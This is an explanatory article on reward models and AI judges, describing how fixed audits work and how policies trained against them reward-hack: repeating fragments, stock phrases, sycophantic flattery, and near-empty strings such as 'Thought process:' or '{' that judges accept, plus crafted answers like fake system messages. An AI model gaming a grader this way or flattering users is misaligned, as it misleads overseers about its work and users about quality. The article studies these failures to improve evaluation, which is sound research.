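# Reward Model Exploits That No Fixed Audit Set Contains

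## What is a reward model, and what does a fixed audit of it measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use it in place of human judgment when they train language models, because training requires far more judgments than people could give. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model adjusted in the third step is called the policy, and it gives a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers keep a frozen copy from before that step, called the reference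 policy, for comparison.

A reward model's score is an imperfect proxy for quality. An exploit is a kind of output that scores highly despite its poor quality. To find such weaknesses early, developers run the reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses chosen before they train the policy, and compute accuracies and biases from the scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) imagines a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two. So most training data for reward models consist of preference pairs: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A human annotator or another language model provides the label. The source of the responses also matters because, as Zhao points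 out, if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals and miss subtle questions of truthfulness.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a strength e^r(x, y), where r is the score, and sets the chance that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ equal to y₁'s share of the two strengths. Dividing through by the strength of y₁ leaves a function of the score gap alone:

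P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, a lead of 3 points about 95%. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

When the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05, and when it scores 3 points lower, the loss is about 3.05. Pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the data never determine an absolute level of quality.

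The network is normally a language model with an added linear layer. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, this layer takes the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and produces a single number. The network gives every string of tokens a score, whether or not anything like it appeared in a preference pair.

An AI judge does the same job using a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade answers in words. Lambert's example comes from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, where the judge reads a question and two answers, writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict for A, B or a tie. Other judges see one answer at a time and reply yes or no, which the trainer converts to a reward of 1 or 0. If the judge also has a reference answer to check against, it is a verifier. When a yes/no judge accepts a wrong answer, it gives that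 answer the full reward, which is a blunter mistake than a scalar model makes.

### How a score shapes a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model's score is best-of-n selection, which works without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, but only among responses the policy already produces. An output with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear among 16 samples.

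Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because it changes the probabilities themselves. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, over many rounds. To keep the policy from wandering, developers usually add a KL penalty, so that training maximizes

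average score − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's language fluent and its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Zhao derives the exact optimum of this objective, a policy that gives each response its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. The smaller β is, the more strongly this optimum favors high-scoring responses. If two responses' scores differ by 1 point, it multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A practical algorithm only approximates this optimum and may stop well short of it, but it moves the policy in that direction.

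Many recent training runs use a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares responses with their neighbors. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the quantity that drives the update, known as the advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

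A positive advantage raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it. Suppose four responses score 2, 2, 2 and 6. The last one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If the last score were 2.1 instead, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the lead. Lambert notes that this biases training toward prompts whose scores barely vary. A small scoring error by a flawed reward model can therefore affect the policy as much as a large one when the other responses in the group have equal scores.

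### What a fixed audit measures

The most common measure is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model puts the right response first. RewardBench 2, a benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, introduced, is a good example of what such a set contains. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, with responses from 20 language models or from human writers. In five of the domains each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The wrong responses are wrong in ordinary ways. Some contain a subtle factual error, some break an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", and some answer a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. All of them are the sort of thing a working chatbot might produce. (Even a top score on the benchmark, the benchmark's makers caution, does not ensure a good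 policy after training.)

Auditors also correlate scores with surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) defines several that a program can compute, including length, the number of characters in the response, and overlap, the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the query. A plain correlation can mislead because the feature may also correlate with real quality. On some prompts annotators favor the longer answer for good reason, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods of removing the link between length and score more than doubled the failure rate on such prompts.

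A paired test avoids this problem by keeping the content fixed and changing one feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built such a test from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each problem, they took an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should rank the padded version above the incorrect answer as often as it does the shorter one. None of the five reward models they tested did so. An older model was more accurate when the correct answer was padded, while several newer ones were less accurate, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for verbosity when curating the training data. In a second test, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

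*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports both a paired test of reward models and the results of the optimization that followed. The researchers deliberately built a policy whose better answers tended to mention "AI" and whose worse answers did not. They had GPT-4.1 rank the policy's responses and trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. Only the chosen response contained the keyword in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%. For the audit, they had GPT-4.1-mini write two responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The two responses had similar content, but one used the word "AI" often. The researchers scored both with their own reward model and with four outside ones.

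| Reward model | Mean score with "AI" | Mean score without | Share of pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the skewed pairs | 5.84 | 5.23 | 76.9% |
| Skywork-Reward | 3.18 | 7.70 | 24.2% |
| SARM | −0.07 | −0.04 | 13.8% |
| URM | 8.96 | 10.53 | 12.9% |
| QRM | 2.75 | 3.11 | 30.3% |

Each model has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row. For the model in the first row, the keyword adds 0.61 points on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives an answer with the keyword a 65% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer without it. Although this bias is modest, the share of the policy's responses that contained the keyword rose from 19.4% to 100% under PPO with β at only 0.001.

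All four outside reward models scored the keyword version lower in the paired test, yet best-of-n selection with any of them still increased the use of "AI". The paired test correctly measured the effect of the word with everything else equal. In this policy's output, however, answers with the keyword also tended to be better in other ways, and selection acts on the total score.

The usual measure for a judge that answers yes or no is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts. A judge that accepts 30 of 1,000 wrong answers has a rate of 3%. This rate is an average over the wrong answers that the auditor happened to collect, so a different collection can give a very different rate.

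### Exaggerated biases and absent outputs

One way a policy can go wrong is by exaggerating a bias that the audit measured, as in the keyword experiment. Length is a common example. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, and reward models learn length as a proxy for quality. The policy then writes longer responses that are no better.

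The bias can also favor short answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training a policy on scores from a frozen network with such a bias. Responses shrank by 73% within 100 steps, and the policy stopped reasoning. Over the run, the gap between the policy's reward and its true accuracy widened from 0.19 to 0.70. Across four strengths of bias correction, from none to full, response length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%, so the policy still responded to whatever dependence on length remained.

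This kind of exaggeration can do serious damage, and an audit does not reliably prevent it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, says that evaluating its AI judge's length bias offline and trying to fix it in advance frequently failed to prevent the bias from taking hold during training. But the developers knew to watch length, so they tracked it throughout the run and checked whether longer outputs improved task success.

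In the other kind of failure, the policy settles on a kind of output that the audit set does not contain. Suppose it drifts toward answering every prompt by repeating one fragment of text up to the length limit. Ranking accuracy would not detect this, because it depends only on how the reward model orders the responses in the set. An auditor could correlate the score with repetitiveness, but if all the responses in the set have similarly little repetition, the coefficient gives no information about extreme repetition. A paired test would work if someone had thought of repetition and written the pairs. A false-positive rate covers such answers only if the auditor included some among the wrong answers.

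The two failures partly overlap. A policy that writes 5,000-word solutions to grade-school problems also goes beyond anything in the test by Fein and colleagues, whose padded answers averaged 477 words. Both policies have therefore moved outside the audit set's support, meaning the responses that a distribution or dataset produces with more than negligible probability. The difference is that the developer already had a measurement of the length bias, whose sign matched the direction the policy later took, but had no measurement of how the reward model scores the repeated fragment. A reward model could do well on all four measures and still give that fragment its highest score.

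## What strange outputs have trained policies produced?

In ordinary training, with nobody trying to fool the scorer, policies have produced high-scoring repeated fragments, two-word summaries, excessive ellipses, and a German hotel review as the translation of hundreds of unrelated sentences. Calling such an output an exploit requires evidence from outside the scorer that the output is bad. That evidence can come from human raters, a second metric, a gold score (a stand-in for true quality that isn't used to train the policy), or sometimes just a glance at the text.

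In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They optimized several policies against it using PPO with KL penalties of different strengths, and labelers compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' approval fell further behind the reward model's predictions, until its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences. This is overoptimization, training past the point where a higher score still goes with higher true quality. The experiment used an earlier version of the reward model. The largest final version did well on fixed tests. For example, it scored an original summary above one with the participants' roles swapped 97.2% of the time.

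The strange outputs in other reports fall into four groups: repetition, odd formats, stock phrases and loss of language. Some cases fit more than one.

### Repetition

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an unusually complete example in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their reward model only 70 million. They trained the reward model on pairs of responses from the starting policy. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to choose the winner of each pair and to supply the gold score.

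One prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The overoptimized policy began with passable business prose about donations and transparency, then slid into "ensure integrity and integrity" and finally into long loops of "ensure quality and quality", without ever naming a company. The small reward model gave this answer 7.1, while the gold score was −0.9. The two scales need not match, so the gap means little by itself. The trend over training is more informative, because the small model's scores kept rising while the gold score began a steep decline after a few thousand steps. The gold scorer is also a neural network and could be wrong, but the answer is clearly useless even without its score.

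Machine translation provides more examples, because researchers often train translation models directly on automatic quality metrics. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models on six metrics, one at a time. They used minimum risk training, which generates several candidate translations of a sentence and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One of the metrics, BARTScore, scores a translation by the probability that a language model assigns to it. After training on BARTScore, the German-to-English model translated many different sentences as repetitions of "Mallorca!" The two most common versions made up 278 of its outputs on a test set of 3,003 sentences. Scores on the other metrics fell in every language pair. Yan and colleagues suspect that a metric built on generation probabilities gives high scores to whatever text is easy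 to generate.

Outputs can also become more repetitive while the average score rises. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a German-to-English translator on a compact version of BLEURT, a neural network that learned from human ratings to score a translation against a reference translation. The test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of source passages longer than 180 tokens grew steadily more repetitive, as measured by the share of three-token sequences that were repeats. Long translations with a share above 40% averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, and those with a share below 20% averaged 42.3, so the metric did not discourage repetition. The problem persisted even with a large KL penalty.

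Early chat models apparently produced similar outputs. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 9*, list repeating the word "Javascript" over and over as one sign of an over-optimized model. The slides do not tie this behavior to a particular reward model or run, so it is little more than an illustration.

### Odd formats

Some policies use recognizable words but produce a response in the wrong form. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a summarizer to write one summary faithful to every article in a cluster. The reward came from a faithfulness classifier that was 79% accurate on held-out data. More than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long. Summaries this short can hardly contradict an article, and Pang and colleagues concede that the articles may technically entail them, but they are worthless as summaries.

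Near-empty outputs also work on AI judges, some of which accept "Thought process:" or a lone "{" as the answer to a problem.

A Chinese-to-English translation model trained by Pang and colleagues began adding ellipses to its translations. Using translations in which experts had marked the errors, they trained a network to predict whether each token belonged to an error-free stretch, and used that prediction as the token's reward. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses, so the network gave "..." a reward close to 1. As training went on, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, a metric that counts word overlap with a reference translation, was 23.1 for a conventionally trained model and never exceeded 21.0 for the optimized ones. The drop is modest and BLEU is a crude metric, but nothing in these scores suggests that the extra ellipses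 helped.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on prompts that asked for a number of animals. A second model, LLaVA, described each picture in words, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Drawing the right number of animals is hard for an image generator, and the policy instead learned to write the number, or something like it, in the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Anyone can confirm the error by counting the turtles. Researchers already knew that models like LLaVA could mistake a written label for the thing itself, and called exploiting this a typographic attack. Here, ordinary reward maximization led to the same exploit without an attacker.

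### Stock phrases

The strangest stock phrase is probably a hotel review. When Yan and colleagues trained their English-to-German model on the full version of BLEURT, its most frequent output on the test set began "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("The hotel's location was basically excellent"). The model gave exactly this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version with one letter capitalized differently for another 386. The review also contains "hilfehilfsbereit", which is not a German word, in place of "hilfsbereit" (helpful).

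A translation model trained to maximize BLEURT produced a review that scored highly against unrelated references. BLEURT compares a translation with a reference without using the source sentence, and its values mostly lie between 0 and 1. The review scored 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." During training, BLEURT improved by about 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET, another neural metric, fell below zero.

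A policy can also learn to overuse a single word. In another run of the Chinese-to-English experiment, Pang and colleagues found that the policy used "conduct" where it made no sense, as in a sentence saying that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" about the Zika virus. "Conduct" made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data, but experts had accepted about 95% of its occurrences. In a different run, the policy overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that if a developer suppressed one such token, the policy would start overusing others that are harder to spot.

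*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model trained with a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing, and the training run collapsed. The paper covers this case in one appendix figure, and the collapse is the main evidence that the apologies did harm.

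OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. The habit grew over later versions. It was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. These figures imply that responses with that personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses without it.

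To find out why mentions of goblins and gremlins had increased, OpenAI compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with the rewards for other outputs on the same task. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, favored outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Developers had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when that personality was not in use. OpenAI attributes this to the behavior transferring from one condition to the other, probably strengthened by a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

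Whether this output was bad is partly a matter of taste. One user quoted in Futurism's *Creature Feature* said OpenAI's coding tool had used the phrase "goblin with a flashlight" when referring to a bug fix. Users and employees complained, but OpenAI admits that a single mention of a goblin could be charming. The case is clear evidence that a reward signal can produce an odd habit, but much weaker evidence that the answers got worse.

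Flattery is a more serious habit that also seems to come from a reward signal. According to Lambert, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it on April 28 because the model would validate nearly anything. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model praised this as claiming "identity as God". In Lambert's summary, OpenAI explained that the update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and ordinary testers preferred it. Only expert testers noticed that something felt off, and no evaluation was tracking flattery.

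### Loss of language

Policies that lose language entirely are harder to find in reports of ordinary training against a learned scorer. Pang and colleagues mention a negotiating agent from 2017 that ended up producing nonsensical sentences because its reward did not specify how to score them. Their own "conduct" translations show a partial loss of language.

In the best-known image example, Black and colleagues rewarded their generator for images that compress badly, and its pictures eventually lost all recognizable content and turned into high-frequency noise. The reward was the size of the compressed file, which a program computes exactly, and noise really is hard to compress, so the scores were correct. The result shows how far optimization can move a generator's output away from meaningful images when the reward allows it, but it isn't evidence about errors in learned reward models. High-scoring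 gibberish in text is well documented, but mostly by researchers who deliberately searched for it.

### Which outputs were absent from earlier data?

The strange outputs a policy produces depend on how the wrong score arose. Pang and colleagues distinguish three causes: label errors, accidental correlations in the data, and gaps in what the data cover. They demonstrate each with a Sudoku generator that they deliberately set up to fail. The policy receives the first part of a valid grid and has to complete it. A small network estimates whether the result is valid, and a program can check whether that estimate is right.

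In a test of label errors, the network was trained on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones mislabeled as valid. Those 500 were the only training grids that ended in 7. The network was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it approved every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid.

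Nearly all the invalid grids in the data happened to repeat a number among their last nine cells. The network reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out grids, and the policy learned to avoid these repeats. In the first 1,500 steps, 92.8% of its outputs without these repeats were still invalid. A similar accidental correlation explains the ellipses and "conduct". Both were usually harmless in the annotated translations, and the network treated them as signs of quality.

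Pang and colleagues created a gap in coverage by training the network only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly approved 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. The policy's reward again climbed above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. The network's accuracy on held-out grids was 96.5% because those grids also all ended in 1.

The real cases vary in how much is known about the data behind them.

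| Output | What earlier data contained | Absent or exaggerated? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of at most two tokens | No summary shorter than 7 tokens | Absent | Pang and colleagues |
| Highly repetitive translations | 58 of 247,157 translations with over 40% repeated sequences | Nearly absent | Pang and colleagues |
| "ensure quality and quality" | Responses from the starting policy | Probably absent at this length | Yang and colleagues |
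| Hotel review | Many similar hotel reviews | Exaggerated | Yan and colleagues |
| "..." and "conduct" | Both, usually in error-free stretches | Exaggerated | Pang and colleagues |
| Apologies | A pattern that the reward model picked up in training | Exaggerated | Huang and colleagues |
| Goblins | Creature words in some rewarded outputs | Exaggerated | OpenAI |

The published evidence does not settle whether "Mallorca!" or the lettering above the turtles was absent before training. Only the tiny summaries plainly were. In this small collection, policies more often exaggerated something that already existed. Translations with an ellipsis, for example, already existed, so an auditor could have included one in a fixed set, and only the frequency with which the policy produced them changed.

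The corpus used to train the translation models was full of hotel reviews, and Yan and colleagues think that BLEURT's training data was similarly skewed because it came partly from similar sources. The text of the hotel review may therefore have been familiar to BLEURT, but a dataset can contain plenty of hotel reviews without containing one as the translation of "123". Whether a response lies within the support of the data therefore depends on the prompt or reference that accompanies it, as well as on its wording.

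### Why the cases give no frequency

A developer whose training run collapses will usually change the settings and start again, and has little reason to publish the failed results. Published papers can also leave failures out of their main results. Black and colleagues openly state that, for each method, they picked by hand the last saved version of the model before it began to deteriorate. They used those versions for the sample images in the body of the paper and put the turtles and the noise in an appendix.

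Conspicuous failures are also more likely to be reported. Futurism notes that OpenAI published its explanation of the goblins after the media had covered them. Goblins are easy to notice in an answer about software. If the same reward had favored "moreover", the habit might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The experiments don't establish how often these failures occur either. Pang and colleagues say they aimed to show that such failures exist, and they leave open how easily the failures arise in practice. Yan and colleagues come closest to giving a rate, because they report the harmless runs as well as the collapses. Of the seven metric settings they tried on English-to-German translation, two drove BLEU to zero. BLEURT was one of the two, but it caused no such collapse in any of the three directions into English. These counts cover one method and a handful of metrics from 2023 or earlier,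 so they don't provide a failure rate for language models trained on current reward models.

The same caution applies to any trend over time. The two most recent cases of favored wording, the apologies and the goblins, involve fluent text, while many of the older ones end in nonsense. Larger reward models may make outright collapse rarer, but it is equally possible that developers now stop collapsing runs sooner and don't report them.

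## Why do AI judges accept answers that contain nothing?

Two research groups reported in 2025 that AI judges often passed empty responses from policies trained against them, even though the judges had reference answers. Such a judge only has to check whether a response reaches the same result as the reference, so a response that reaches no result should always fail.

### A run that collapsed to two words

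*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is a general chat model about ten times larger that compared each response with the reference answer and replied yes or no. The training objective included a KL penalty with β = 0.01.

During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to the reference model. The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct. With a yes/no reward, an opener that passes 90% of the time gets more reward on average than real attempts to solve the problem that pass less often.

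*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors by automatic checkers, describes a later experiment in which 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics also collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs.

### Ten near-empty answers

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues chose ten responses and submitted each one as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. Four of the responses were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The benchmarks were GSM8K, the harder MATH, problems from the AIME (a contest for strong high-school students), and two general question sets, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues instructed the general chat models to answer no if a solution was unclear, incomplete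 or ambiguous.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Response and benchmark in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
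| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Developers fine-tuned Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM to check answers. The other judges are general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, and researchers have since run similar tests on newer ones.

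The worst case matters more than the average, because one working string is enough for a policy to exploit the judge. On AIME problems, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time but "Solution" only 0.1% of the time. An auditor who had tried only "Solution" would have called the verifier safe.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not reveal the problem. On 500 genuine answers from a language model, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B also scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a human-labeled benchmark for this kind of judge.

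### A verifier with better audit scores

The other discovery came from a project to improve mathematical training. Many developers check math answers with a program that applies fixed rules. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that such programs almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of right ones, often because of differences in notation. One program rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected.

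This verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers that it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62.

The researchers then trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using GRPO with no KL penalty and each version of the verifier in turn. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses as a gold score, which they call the oracle reward. With the original verifier, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward. With the fine-tuned one, the two diverged after about 450 iterations. The training reward surged, and the oracle reward fell steeply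 toward the end of the run. GPT-4o also accepted near-empty answers in the test above, so the oracle reward may have overstated how well the failing policy did.

Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. The rewards separated again when the researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of training questions.

| Training questions | Test | Rules alone | Rules and fine-tuned verifier | Rules and best other generative verifier |
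|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six math benchmarks | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six math benchmarks | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The math scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out the damage done after the collapse. On DeepScaleR, the main harm was lost improvement. On the science questions, the policy ended about where it had started, at 36.4.

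The experiment doesn't establish that fine-tuning made the verifier exploitable, because the researchers also changed the prompt. The original prompt included the reference and the response but not the question, and it instructed the verifier to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt added the question and left out that instruction.

A follow-up test makes the cause even less clear. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of answer and paired them with 471 problems. Two types, empty symbols and gibberish, came from exploits the policy had found. The researchers devised the rest, including fake system messages, hidden HTML comments and claims such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct." The fine-tuned verifier accepted more of the empty symbols than the original did (29.5% against 23.6%) but less of the gibberish (10.6% against 20.8%). The original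 verifier was therefore vulnerable to both exploits, yet no policy exploited it. The researchers guess that their policies were too weak to find its weaknesses, but they did not test this.

### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the problem itself and compared its solution with the reference. If the two matched, it could accept the response whatever it contained. They hypothesize that large judges tend to do this.

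They did test one consequence of it. A judge that never sees the question cannot solve it, so they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. This is a large effect and a cheap fix for mathematics. But on NaturalReasoning the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge was still accepting half of the near-empty answers with no question to solve, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation. (Outside mathematics, a judge also often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.)

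*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the idea that judges may accept empty answers because they draw on their own knowledge. The researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against whatever reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge dropped from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the false reference matched what it believed, so judges evidently do bring in their own knowledge. However, the typical error was to reject an answer that matched the reference, and the test included no empty answers. The effect was also much smaller in a newer model, GPT-5, which lost only 2.3 points on the same questions.

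The written reasoning of the exploited verifier suggests a slightly different mechanism, in which the verifier fills in the missing answer itself. One problem asked for the sum of 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy's response was "{". In its reasoning, the verifier treated this as a set containing only 0.3 and equated the set with the number, so it accepted the response. It could have taken 0.3 from the reference or worked it out from the question.

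*LogicGraph* (2026) reports a similar error with formal proofs. One derivation left out a necessary rule, and the language-model judges still marked the step as valid, while a formal checker rejected it. If judges fill in gaps themselves, that would explain why a broken or barely started answer passes, but it explains the gibberish less well. In one published case, the verifier copied out part of a random string, stopped reasoning, and marked the string as equivalent to 2,039,191.

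### Reasoning, voting and size

An obvious remedy is to have the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four judges, sampling five verdicts for each answer and taking the majority. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten strings, first with an immediate verdict and then with reasoning and a vote.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
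|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

The remedy helped in some cases and made the problem much worse in others. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the safer judges, it raised the rate of accepting answers with no content almost sevenfold on grade-school problems.

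When the four judges reasoned before giving a verdict, they all accepted the most near-empty answers on the easiest problems and the fewest on the hardest. Self-solving would produce this pattern, because a judge that works through an easy problem usually arrives at the reference answer and may then credit the response with it. When the judges gave immediate verdicts, only Qwen2.5-72B showed the same pattern. LLaMA3-8B accepted slightly more near-empty answers on AIME than on GSM8K, and a model of its size could not have solved most AIME problems without writing out its reasoning. A simpler cause, perhaps a general bias toward accepting answers, probably explains those errors, but none of these experiments establishes the cause.

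Voting only corrects errors that a judge makes less than half the time. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer 80% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 94% of the time. The experiment combined reasoning with voting, so it can't separate their effects. Lee and colleagues separated them in their test with false references. On the science questions, GPT-4o's loss of accuracy grew from 48.7 points to 66.2 with reasoning, and was 65.4 when they added voting. With more plausible false references, reasoning reduced the loss.

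Larger judges are not consistently harder to fool. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest near-empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more than chance would predict. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues, who measured these rates, conjecture that the smallest model matches text literally, somewhat larger ones match meanings too loosely, mid-sized ones compare carefully, and the largest solve the problem themselves.

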